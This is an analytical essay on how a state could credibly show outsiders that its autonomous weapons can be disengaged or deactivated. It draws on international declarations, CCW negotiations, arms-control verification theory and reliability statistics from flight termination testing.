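# How a State Could Show Outsiders That Its Military AI Can Be Switched Off

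## What has to be shown, and to whom

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Navies have owned such weapons for decades. The American Phalanx gun, which shoots down incoming missiles at close range, works this way when its crew sets it to automatic. Loitering munitions, another kind, circle over an area until their sensors pick up something that fits a stored description, such as the signal of an air-defence radar, and then dive on it. Artificial intelligence has increased the number of things that weapons can recognise without help, and also the number of mistakes they can make.

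Governments have often responded to worries about mistakes by promising that people will be able to switch the system off if it misbehaves. Much less thought has gone into how legislators, allies, adversaries and others outside the state's chain of command could know that the promise is true.

"Switching off" can mean either disengagement or deactivation. Disengagement means breaking off an attack or a task while the system stays switched on, as when a drone turns away from a bus and goes on searching. Deactivation means putting the system into a state in which it cannot act, either permanently or until someone reactivates it, as when a drone lands and cuts power to its warhead and motor. A stop order is a command meant to cause either one, whether it comes from a human or an automatic monitor.

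The stop mechanism is all the hardware, software, communications and procedures that must work for a stop order to take effect. A person or monitoring program has to notice that the weapon is doing the wrong thing, and somebody with the authority to stop it has to decide to do so. The order then has to reach the weapon, usually by radio, even if the weapon is behind a hill or being jammed. The weapon's receiver has to check that the order is genuine, because otherwise the enemy could send a fake one, and the control software has to act on it. Some weapons also have self-deactivation, which happens without an order, for example when a timer or battery runs out.

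### What states have promised

The best-known promise is in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023 and which more than fifty states had endorsed by the end of 2024. It is a political pledge, not a treaty. Under the last of its ten measures, states should have safeguards against failures in military AI, including the ability to respond, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems", when those systems show unintended behaviour. Because these are only examples, an endorsing state that dealt with misbehaving systems in some other way, such as by confining them to an empty stretch of sea, could still claim to have met the measure.

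The American military's own rule is more specific. The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The directive also calls for clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions.

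The termination rule concerns disengagement, and it can operate with no human in the loop if the weapon's own sensors and software detect that it has strayed. This dependence is a weakness, because an enemy can feed a munition false navigation signals. If those signals put its computed position ten kilometres from its real one, the software will not detect the deviation or trigger termination.

The widest discussion has taken place in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which works by consensus, so a single party can block a sentence. From 2024 the group worked on a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling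 text* (2025), in the version of 18 December 2025, lists measures by which states "should" ensure human judgement and control. One is to ensure that the weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" have mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. The draft gives no figure for "timely", and it opens with the reservation that nothing has reached consensus until everything has.

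The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after the text had changed considerably. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a further rolling text of 5 June and draft reports of 7 July and 3 September. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), in den Bosch told delegates the day before adoption that he had amended several of the measures and dropped a paragraph containing a "shall" that some delegations would not accept. He then sent the paragraphs on the human role to an informal session that evening. Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought in last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, at a preparatory meeting covered in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*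 (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia had forced out key safeguards, including a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had selected.

The December clause on deactivation is therefore good evidence of what delegations would provisionally accept at the time, but not a reliable source for the wording of the September report. When in den Bosch summarised the adopted elements for the preparatory meeting, he mentioned human control, risk mitigation and accountability, but not deactivation.

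The report then went to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Austria had asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol, but did not get it. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) notes that the parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. On 20 November they agreed that the experts should go on drafting rules until 2028, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞. The experts are also to recommend whether those rules should have legal force.

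### Whether anyone has to prove it

None of these texts obliges a state to show outsiders that it can stop its weapons. The Declaration comes closest. Its endorsers say that they will "release appropriate information" on how they implement the measures, but each endorser decides what is appropriate, and a press release would do. Where the Declaration deals with auditing, it has states make their methods, data sources and documentation open to "their relevant defense personnel", in other words to insiders. Directive 3000.09 is an internal instruction, and the senior officials who review a weapon under it all work for the department. (Congress has separately required reports on such weapons.)

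The Geneva drafts are also directed inward. In the December text, the GGE on LAWS encouraged states to exchange practices on legal reviews, the checks a state makes on whether a new weapon is lawful. The exchange is voluntary and subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Testing is meant to make the weapon's capabilities and limits understood, and the accompanying training and guidance are for commanders and operators. States must have effective "internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents that may have broken the laws of war. None of these provisions gives outsiders a right to see anything.

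Shortly before the report was adopted, Türkiye stated for the record that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations and should not be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. At the preparatory meeting, Russia said that each state may choose its own forms and methods of human control. If every state chooses its own method and keeps the details secret, outsiders cannot even compare one state's claims with another's.

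Reluctant military powers are not solely to blame for this. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has pressed harder than most for a binding treaty. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks for two new provisions in the July draft, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule restricting targets to objects that are military by nature. Neither provision deals with evidence for third parties. The debate in Geneva has been about what the rules should be, and has hardly touched on how one state would convince another that it follows them.

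### Four claims in one

A minister who tells parliament "we can switch it off" is making at least four claims:

1. A stop mechanism exists.
2. It works under operating conditions.
3. The weapons actually in the field carry it.
4. Someone would use it in time.

All four have to hold, and evidence for one of them may be worth nothing for the others.

The easiest claim to show is that an off switch exists. A design document or a single successful stop on a test range is enough. This claim is also the least necessary to show, because few people doubt that engineers can build a radio-controlled off switch.

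Operating conditions are the terrain, communications, jamming, software version and mission for which a state claims a test result holds. A stop order that gets through on a desert range with a clear line of sight may not get through in a city where the enemy is jamming the band. The ICRC specifically said the July draft had to keep testing in "realistic and variable operational environments", and it was right, because an enemy will try to create the conditions the tests left out. The software version matters because software changes so often. Under the Declaration, states should check that critical safety features have not degraded in systems that keep learning or updating.

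The December text provides for a new legal review when a modification significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or the weapon's anticipated effects. This leaves a gap, because a new radio that delays stop orders by five seconds does not obviously meet either condition.

Showing that the fielded weapons carry the mechanism requires evidence about the inventory, which can be hard to provide. The prototype that passed its tests may have a receiver that the cheaper production model lacks. Units at the front modify drones with whatever parts they have. Directive 3000.09 lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, when there is also more pressure to take shortcuts.

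It is also hard to define "the weapon". The September report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network of sensors, analytical software and launchers, this combination is not fixed: one node may find the target today and another tomorrow. Sari is concerned with the legal definition, but the changing combination also makes the weapon harder to switch off. Deactivating one launcher does not stop the attack if the software has already passed the target to another.

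That leaves the people. For a stop to come in time, the time to notice the error, to decide, to send the order and for the weapon to carry it out must add up to less than the time left before impact:

*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(send) + *t*(act) < *t*(left)

In an invented example, a munition begins its dive ten seconds before impact. The operator needs four seconds to see that the target is a bus and three to decide to stop the attack. The order takes one second to arrive, and the munition needs three more to pull away. That adds up to eleven seconds, so the munition hits the bus even though every part of the stop mechanism worked. An engineer who tested only the radio and the munition would have recorded a stop in four seconds and counted it as a success. The total would be longer if one operator were watching twenty munitions.

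Even when there is time to stop an attack, the officer with authority to do so may not want to, because the attack is otherwise going well or because he has no orders covering the case. Hardware tests can't show whether he would stop it. The available evidence comes from doctrine, training and the record of what officers did in earlier cases, all of which is weaker than a test result.

### What "and/or" does to the claim

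The words "and" and "or" in the December clause change what a state would have to prove. "And" would require every weapon to have both a way for people to deactivate it and an automatic fallback, while "or" requires only one of them. A munition with a twenty-minute timer and no radio receiver therefore satisfies the clause, although nobody can stop it during those twenty minutes. So does a munition with a radio link and no timer, which keeps going until its fuel runs out if the enemy jams the link. A government could truthfully report that all its weapons conform, and an outsider would not know which of these it owned.

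The evidence differs as well. A timer is a small, self-contained device that needs no operator or radio link, so jamming does not affect it. Its failures are mostly ordinary component failures, so a manufacturer can test thousands of timers in heat, in cold and after rough handling, count how many fail to run out, and state a meaningful failure rate. Outsiders also need to know the timer's setting, because "self-deactivation" can mean twenty minutes or thirty days, and the setting determines how long a weapon stays dangerous after its operators lose control of it.

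A stop order depends on people and on a communications link that an enemy has every reason to attack, so its failures, unlike a battery's, are not random. A thousand successful stops against last year's jammer are weak evidence about next year's, because the enemy will have designed the new jammer to attack that link. To demonstrate a stop order, a state therefore has to reveal a good deal about its communications and operators, or ask the audience to take it on trust, whereas it can demonstrate a timer with just a batch of timers and a clock.

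So "can be switched off" is too imprecise to test. A useful claim would specify whether it means a stop order or self-deactivation, and whether the result is disengagement or deactivation. The December clause covers only deactivation and similar measures, while the termination rule in Directive 3000.09 covers only disengagement, so a state could comply with either one without meeting the other.

### Three audiences

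Legislators mostly want to know whether their own armed forces are doing what ministers say, and whether the money bought what it was supposed to buy. They have the best formal access of any outsider. Depending on the country, they can call witnesses, send auditors, hear classified evidence and cut the budget. But nearly everything they learn comes from the ministry they are checking, and few of them could judge a test plan. A legislature with solid information can change the law or stop a programme, but it can also leak that information, which is the usual argument for telling it less.

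Allies have a more practical interest, because the weapon may fly over their soldiers. An allied commander wants to know whether it will break off if it turns towards his own troops, how quickly, and whether he can give the stop order himself or has to contact someone who can. His government's lawyers will ask how much responsibility it bears if a joint operation goes wrong. Allies can get fairly deep access through secrecy agreements and joint exercises, and if they buy the weapon they can take one apart. They can then decide whether to let it fly near their forces. Sharing details with them is risky, because they may sell competing weapons and their networks may be easier to break into than those of the state that owns the weapon.

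For an adversary, the question becomes urgent in a crisis. If a drone crosses the border and destroys a radar, the adversary needs to know whether the strike was ordered or was a malfunction and, if it was a malfunction, whether the state can stop the remaining forty drones. A believable answer might prevent a war. But the adversary sees only what the state chooses to show and what it can learn from spies and wreckage, and it has the strongest motive of the three audiences to misuse what it sees. If it understands the link, it can more easily jam stop orders or, worse, forge them and bring down a whole attack when it chooses. If it knows how the timer is set, it knows how long to stay under cover.

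A state that convinces its rival that it can always stop its weapons also gives up the excuse of an accident, so the next drone that goes astray will look deliberate. Some governments may well prefer to keep that excuse, which gives them a reason to stay silent apart from protecting technical secrets.

### Confidence-building and verification

Diplomats have two terms for showing things to rivals, and the difference matters here. A confidence-building measure is a step, such as notification, observation or exchange of information, meant to reduce mistrust and the risk of unintended war. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, European states, the United States and Canada agreed to give each other at least 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Such notice made the manoeuvres less alarming without proving them harmless, and a failure to give it became a warning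 in itself.

Verification means that another party checks, under agreed rules, whether a state is doing what it promised. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites, compared what they counted with the declared numbers, and watched the missiles being destroyed. The host could not withdraw the inspectors' rights on the day of an inspection. The inspectors also had something definite to check, because they could see whether missiles of a banned type were present.

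Verification thus needs an undertaking precise enough to break and rules for checking it, and the off switch has neither. The Declaration gives deactivation as an example of a safeguard, the December clause uses "should" and "and/or", and the Geneva experts have until 2028 to draft something firmer. Two rivals could agree on more between themselves without waiting for Geneva, and existing proposals for confidence-building measures on military AI might serve as a start. Until there is such an agreement, anything a state shows a rival is voluntary. The state will choose the weapon, the day and the weather, and the rival will have no right to ask for a second test with a jammer on.

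## Theory: what makes such evidence believable, and what it costs to give

A rival who watches a test on the owner's terms learns something, but a pass means little if a state with a defective stop mechanism would probably have passed too. Political scientists call an act a "signal" when a state performs it partly to influence what others conclude, and they largely agree on when a signal deserves belief. As Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, a dishonest sender must lose something by sending it, though an honest one need not.

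Most of that literature is about intentions, such as whether a state really means to fight. Whether a drone turns back on command is a fact about equipment, so difficulty matters here more than expense. Evidence should persuade an observer only to the extent that a state without the ability would find it hard to produce such evidence. A ministry whose drones have no working receiver can issue a press release as easily as any other ministry, but it will struggle to make a drone turn back when a visitor chooses both the drone and the moment.

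### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, shows how large the difference can be. The figures here are an illustration, not measurements. An observer begins by thinking it 50% likely that a stop mechanism is sound, meaning that it works under the operating conditions its owner claims. The owner then stages a demonstration on a day and a range of its own choosing. Of sound systems, 98% would pass. So would 80% of unsound ones, because the owner has picked conditions in which the defect seldom shows. After a pass, the probability that the system is sound is

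(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.55

Now let the observer choose the weapon, the hour and the jamming. Only 95% of sound systems pass this harder test, but only 20% of unsound ones do:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 0.83

Sound systems pass the observer's test slightly less often than the staged demonstration, but a pass is stronger evidence because most unsound systems fail. The strength of the evidence depends on the pass rate of sound systems divided by that of unsound ones, which is about 1.2 for the staged demonstration and 4.75 for the observer's test. Eight staged passes would outweigh one pass in the observer's test, but only if each of the eight gave the defect a new chance to appear. For example, a receiver that fails behind hills will pass all eight demonstrations if they are held on a flat range.

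The observer's initial confidence matters as well. An adversary who begins at 10% rises to 12% after the staged demonstration and to about 35% after its own test, so even good evidence leaves a hostile observer doubtful. Whether that is enough depends on what the observer would do at each level of confidence. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, make this point about the larger problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The rivals need not be certain, only confident enough not to start a preventive war. If an adversary would hold its fire at 70% confidence, the observer's own test in the earlier example would be enough, but the staged demonstration would not.

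### Promises, test ranges and repeated checks

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals about AI into four kinds. A government can tie its own hands with a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models. It can sink money into test facilities at the outset. It can take on instalment costs, which fall due later, such as those of sustained verification. Or it can accept reducible costs, which it pays up front but can offset over time.

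These differ a good deal in value for a stop mechanism. Public commitments look attractive because a government that keeps its word loses nothing by making them. But somebody has to be willing to punish a government that breaks its word, and Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for abandoning threats, or did not punish them at all. A minister who might lose office for misleading parliament about an off switch may well keep it after misleading a hostile foreign ministry.

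A new test range is also weak evidence, because a state whose stop mechanisms keep failing needs one even more than a state whose mechanisms work. Repeated tests are better evidence. If outsiders pick a few weapons from the depot to test every year, a state that can't switch its weapons off has to get lucky every year to pass.

Repeating the test also keeps the evidence current. Patell and Guest argue that a signal can lose its force if the sender grows so powerful that the costs that once restrained it become trivial, or if its leaders change and want different things. A stop mechanism can change faster than a government, so a test passed in March is evidence only about the software version flying that month.

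Repeated tests of the equipment don't test its operators. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American missile-defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it instead. A demonstration beforehand would have truthfully shown that the override worked, without showing whether the operators would use it.

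### Why an honest state may refuse the better test

In the invented example, an owner who knows its system is sound should welcome the observer's test, because the system will pass 95 times in 100. Real governments often refuse such tests, sometimes even when they are not hiding what the observer suspects. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring good enough to show that a state is keeping to a limit on its weapons may also reveal the state's weaknesses to its rival.

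They set this out as a game between a state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Cheating does not pay if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left side is what the cheat could lose. S is the surplus that the agreement creates, and the square bracket is the chance of discovery, which happens if the arming succeeds and becomes obvious (probability λ) or if it has not yet succeeded and the monitors catch it (probability τ). The right side is what the cheat could gain. W is what a newly armed state could expect from a conflict, and V is what it would get once the agreement had collapsed. The cheat gains the difference only if the arming succeeds, but bears the cost k either way. The factor δ discounts the future.

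This inequality sets a minimum for τ, the quality of the monitoring. A separate condition sets a maximum, because the watching state also learns things that would help it in a war, and beyond some point it would do better to exploit them than to keep the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible that both sides would keep. Coe and Vaynman show that an agreement would always be possible if monitoring gave away nothing of military use.

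Their historical cases fit this well. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain worried most about a friendly country, France, which relied on a British guarantee against Germany and would have found out how little Britain had to back it.

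Iraq is the harsher example. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran both his personal security and the concealment of weapons. He feared that the United States would use what the inspectors saw to help overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials mistook the obstruction for proof of hidden weapons. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of guilty states and 70% of innocent ones would refuse such inspections. By Bayes' rule, a refusal should then lower an observer's confidence in the state's innocence from 50% to about 44%, too small a change to justify an invasion.

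The same reasoning applies to a state that declines to show its off switch, though the fit with arms control is imperfect. Missile limits restrain something the owner wants, whereas its commanders usually want an off switch. The owner therefore has little to gain by cheating in peacetime, and fairly light monitoring might be enough. In war, if the enemy is jamming the link, a unit can keep its drones in the fight by setting them to ignore a loss of contact, a change that takes only minutes. Outsiders would then need more monitoring just when the owner can least tolerate being watched.

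Outsiders also can't do much of the monitoring from a distance, because a satellite can't show how a drone would respond to a stop order that hasn't been sent. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 worked without inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in plain view. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that governments could find it harder to judge one another's strength as military capability shifts into software.

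### When a working switch looks like a broken one

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) apply the argument to particular technologies. They classified 24 kinds of armament by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they see more of a country's other activities when the technology is widely used. Military and civilian nuclear plants are hard to tell apart but fairly isolated from the rest of a country's forces, so states have tolerated intrusive inspections of them. Vaynman and Volpe place cyber weapons and modern drones in a "dead zone" for arms control, where the uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widespread.

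Anti-satellite weapons show how negotiations can fail when weapons are hard to distinguish from civilian technology and inspections could reveal too much. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In the talks of 1978–79, the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not an anti-satellite weapon, but could not devise a way for the Soviets to check. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed for a ban could pose an unacceptable risk of disclosing information.

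Vaynman and Volpe left components out of their data, and a stop mechanism is a component, so their record of failed agreements does not test the point directly, but the reasoning still applies. An inspector would have to distinguish a drone that will obey a stop order from one that will not. The two may look identical even with the casing off, because the difference can lie in a few lines of code. The stop order often travels over the same radio as target data and position reports, and other weapons may carry that radio too. An inspector who learned enough about the radio link to vouch for the off switch would also learn a great deal about everything else that uses it.

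Engineers could reduce this second difficulty by building the stop mechanism as a separate unit, with its own receiver and a switch that cuts power to the warhead. Inspectors could then open that unit and leave the rest of the weapon closed. The separate unit would add weight and one more part that can fail, and inspectors would still have to confirm that nothing in the weapon bypasses it.

For AI in general, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should try to manage behaviour instead of capabilities. They admit that a violation then comes to light only after the damage is done. A test range partly solves this problem for off switches, because observers can watch whether drones with dummy warheads turn back, without reading any code.

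Arms control offers a precedent for revealing one fact while hiding the details around it. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then later realised that it could not accept them itself. For the second round, it devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles made there. The Soviet leadership concluded that its generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting the country. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic changes, such as a new leadership, can make states that expect deception willing to gamble on intensive verification.

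An equivalent for the off switch would be a test rig that reports only whether the weapon stopped within an agreed time. A neutral third party could also run the test and report the result, though both sides would have to trust it, and Iraq's experience is not encouraging. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways of checking claims about AI while keeping models, data and code confidential. It deals with large data centres, not weapons, and many of the technical methods still need substantial development.

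### Does the off switch become a target?

Officers object that when a state proves it has an off switch, the enemy learns what to jam, imitate or seize. Armed forces have long had the same worry about being able to destroy their own missiles after launch, and it is partly justified.

Jamming a stop order seldom helps an enemy, because the weapon carries on attacking him. (He might want that if the weapon had strayed towards its owner's troops, or if he hoped to blame the owner for a massacre.) Jamming becomes a real defence when the weapon deactivates itself whenever it loses contact, because the enemy then needs only enough radio noise, with no code or captured equipment. This design would most reassure a nervous neighbour, but it is also the easiest to defeat, so the objection is strongest here. Knowing that a stop order exists helps the enemy little, so the owner has to protect the weapon's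 response to lost contact instead.

To forge a stop order, an enemy needs the key, a secret number that the sender uses to prove an order is genuine. Cryptographers have long followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A stop mechanism built on that rule stays secure when its existence becomes public. It still needs protection against replay, in which the enemy records a real stop order and sends it again later. A guest with a receiver could record the order during a demonstration. The owner can put a serial number in each order so that the weapon ignores repeats, and can use keys for the demonstration that it never uses again.

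The guest could also record the radio signal's frequency and form, which would help anyone who wants to build a jammer. An owner can avoid this leak by demonstrating the shutdown on a peacetime channel and keeping its wartime channel in reserve, but then the guest has evidence only about the peacetime channel.

The danger from captured equipment depends mainly on where the secret keys are kept. If every drone in a batch carries the same key, capturing one may expose them all. If orders are digitally signed, a drone can check orders but not issue them, so the enemy gains much less by capturing it. A captured control station is more dangerous because drones will accept its orders until somebody cancels its authority. Publicity adds little to that danger, since any competent enemy is already looking for control stations.

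The nearest evidence on whether an enemy would use such an opening concerns nuclear command systems. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes war games that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with officers, officials and academics. Many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system did so, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with that option went on to launch a nuclear attack. Players in a game risk nothing, so the percentages may not carry over to real governments, but the games are still a good reason to assume that an enemy would exploit a weakness it knew about.

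Inspection equipment can create a new vulnerability. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification mechanisms that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. For weapons, a stricter rule is safer. A monitoring device should record whether a stop order took effect but have no means of sending one, because otherwise inspectors could switch the weapon off themselves.

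| Information | Value to an honest observer | Value to an enemy | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a mechanism exists, and whether it disengages or deactivates the weapon | Low on its own | Very low | Publish |
| How the owner tested it: number of trials, who chose the conditions, whether there was jamming | High | Low, if the owner withholds the jamming strength at which stops fail | Publish |
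| Frequencies and form of the radio signal | Low | High | Keep secret |
| Keys | None | Very high | Keep secret |
| Response to lost contact | High, above all in a crisis | High | Keep secret, but consider publishing an upper limit |

Only the response to lost contact is of high value to both. An adversary with stray drones overhead badly wants to know what they will do if the link fails, so the owner has good reason not to say. The owner can partly resolve this by promising a limit, for example that no munition stays armed for more than six hours after losing contact. This doesn't reveal whether a munition disarms after ten seconds or five hours. Observers could test the promise without learning the actual time if the owner cut the link and let them see the weapon only after six hours.

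### Whether a force that can be recalled still deters

The last drawback of showing that a military AI can be switched off is that it can weaken deterrence. Thomas Schelling, the American economist whose books of the 1960s shaped the modern theory of threats, observed that a threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would also ruin the side that makes it. One remedy is to give up the ability to back down. In his version of the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the car. A state that can switch off its military AI keeps the ability to back down, so it can't use this remedy to make its threats believable.

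The Soviet system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter is the usual example of a military system that can't be switched off. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes it as automatic and largely irrevocable. Schwartz and Horowitz describe it as only semi-automatic. In their account, if its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and it had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a bunker, who could still have declined to fire.

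Schwartz and Horowitz also tested whether automation makes a threat more believable. In September 2023 they asked 800 people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft there. Some read that Vladimir Putin would make the final decision, and others read that a computer would. The computer group put the chance of a launch about 12 percentage points higher, and 20% of them strongly opposed crossing Russia's red line, compared with 10.9% of the Putin group.

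Two later experiments, one with about 1,060 members of the public and one with 117 members of parliament, dropped the sentence about who or what would decide, because a real system might well have an override. Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence for automation's advantage across all three studies "somewhat inconsistent". The experiments also compared automated launches with human ones, and did not test what difference it makes if the owner can call off a launch. They make Schelling's point plausible for nuclear threats but don't establish how large the effect is.

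Schelling also saw that a threat needs an assurance. As Yoder puts it, "stop or I'll shoot" works only with the implied assurance "and if you do I won't", because someone who expects to be shot anyway has no reason to stop. A state that has launched autonomous weapons can give that assurance only if it can call them off. CNAS similarly argues that using autonomous systems in a crisis commits leaders to actions fixed in advance, even if they would rather not be bound. A working off switch restores their choice, which gives the other side something to bargain for.

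Which effect is stronger depends on the threat and on what the adversary fears. The loss of deterrence should be stronger where the owner would have good reasons not to carry out the threat. The standard example is nuclear retaliation on behalf of an ally; Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would trade New York for Paris. The loss may also be stronger for a small state that relies on drones as a tripwire against a much more powerful neighbour, since the neighbour will expect to pressure it into recalling them. If the adversary can trigger the stop itself, the threat will have little deterrent effect.

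Most autonomous weapons raise no such difficulty. Shooting down aircraft or destroying a radar with a loitering munition is not suicidal, so a state can credibly threaten to do it without giving up control, and being able to recall the weapon barely weakens the threat. The value of reassuring the adversary should then outweigh any loss of deterrence, provided Yoder's three conditions hold. The adversary must be unsure of the owner's aims, those aims must not be hopelessly opposed to its own, and it must be able to protect itself in a way that would hurt the owner, such as by striking first. A border crisis after a drone has gone astray will often meet all three.

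Even then, the off switch reassures outsiders only about accidents and runaway escalation, because weapons that can be recalled are as useful to an aggressor as to a peaceful state. Yoder adds that cooperative gestures from a rising power are weak evidence of how it will behave once it is stronger, because a hostile state in the same position would make them too. Even a perfect test of the switch therefore gives little reassurance to an adversary that expects a deliberate attack.

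## Test reports: what a record of successful stops can prove

For outsiders, a state's record of its own tests is probably the most useful thing it could publish about its off switch without helping an enemy much. Its value depends on what the state includes. An outsider told only that the system has stopped on command 308 times can't tell how often it failed to stop, or whether anyone was jamming it.

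Engineers have long kept fuller records for a similar device, the flight termination system. Missiles and drones on military test ranges often carry one to bring them down if they head towards people. A safety officer sends a radio order, and the system cuts the engine, breaks open the rocket motor or forces the control surfaces over so that the vehicle can't glide. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), known as RCC 319, sets out the requirements for American ranges. The Esrange Space Center in northern Sweden follows the same standard with minor changes, according to SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process*, so engineers in at least two countries already read such records against nearly the same requirements.

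The comparison has limits, since flight termination is a crude and irreversible kind of deactivation. Ranges also require the system to protect the public during tests, and missiles in service generally fly without it. The ranges therefore offer a method for testing a stop mechanism, but no evidence that the weapons in a state's depots have one.

### What a useful report contains

An entry in a good report might read like this invented one:

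> The tests used loitering munitions from production batch 17, running control software 4.2. Range safety staff sent 310 stop orders over 22 days, 120 of them under jamming, and chose when to send each one. Two munitions failed to stop, both under jamming. Half of the stops took effect within 0.8 seconds of the order, and the slowest took 3.1 seconds. In 40 further flights the testers cut the link, and every munition disarmed within the published limit.

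The batch and software version tie the result to particular weapons. The Range Commanders Council goes further and requires a serial number or other identification for each result, along with the test conditions, any analysis done in place of a test, and every failure with its correction. A result that meets the specification can still count as an anomaly if it is unlike the results from other units, because the difference may be the first sign of a defect. American civil launch rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Support systems* (2012) also require the report to include any trend in the failures.

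The testers have to decide what counts as a stop before they begin. A munition that pulls away too late to miss its target has failed, and so has one that responds only to the third order. On most American ranges, the delay between the command and the termination should be no more than 250 milliseconds. The range then has to add the time taken by tracking, displays, radio transmission and the safety officer's reaction. A report should give the slowest times as well as the typical one, because an average can look excellent even when one stop in fifty comes too late.

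Behaviour after a loss of contact needs its own trials. A range system can have a fail-safe timer that starts when the receiver loses a valid signal and triggers termination if the signal does not return in time. Engineers set the timer to suit the vehicle and test it by deliberately cutting the signal. For its own weapons, a state need only report how many disarmed within the maximum time it has promised.

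Outsiders also need to know who ran the tests. On an American range, safety staff control a missile's termination system, rather than the missile's developer. They operate the consoles, approve test procedures in advance and may watch any test, normally with 30 days' notice. After a failure, the developer must leave the equipment untouched until it has contacted the safety staff, and must report the failure within a day. The Pentagon's test office is meant to provide the same separation between tester and builder. A foreign government will trust this separation less than a domestic legislator would, because the safety staff and the developer's customer may both answer to the same defence ministry.

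### How many stops are enough

Let *R* be the reliability of the stop mechanism, the probability that a stop order works under the tested conditions. If the trials are independent, the probability that all *n* orders work is *R*ⁿ.

Suppose an observer wants to rule out a reliability below 0.99. A system with a reliability of exactly 0.99 would get through 299 trials without a failure slightly less than 5% of the time, and a worse system would do so even less often. A clean record of that length would therefore be an unlikely stroke of luck for a system below the standard. Engineers describe this as showing a reliability of 0.99 at 95% confidence. In general, a clean record shows reliability *R* at confidence *C* when

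*R*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*, or equivalently *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln *R*

| Stops in a row without a failure | Reliability shown at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 299 | 0.99 |
| 2,995 | 0.999 |

Twenty successful stops in a row are weak evidence of reliability, because a system that fails one time in eight would still have about a 7 percent chance of stopping every time. Showing that a system stops 99.9 percent of the time takes about ten times as many trials as showing that it stops 99 percent of the time.

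The 95% means only that a system below the standard would rarely have produced such a record. It is not the probability that the system meets the standard, which also depends, as with the staged demonstration, on what the observer believed beforehand.

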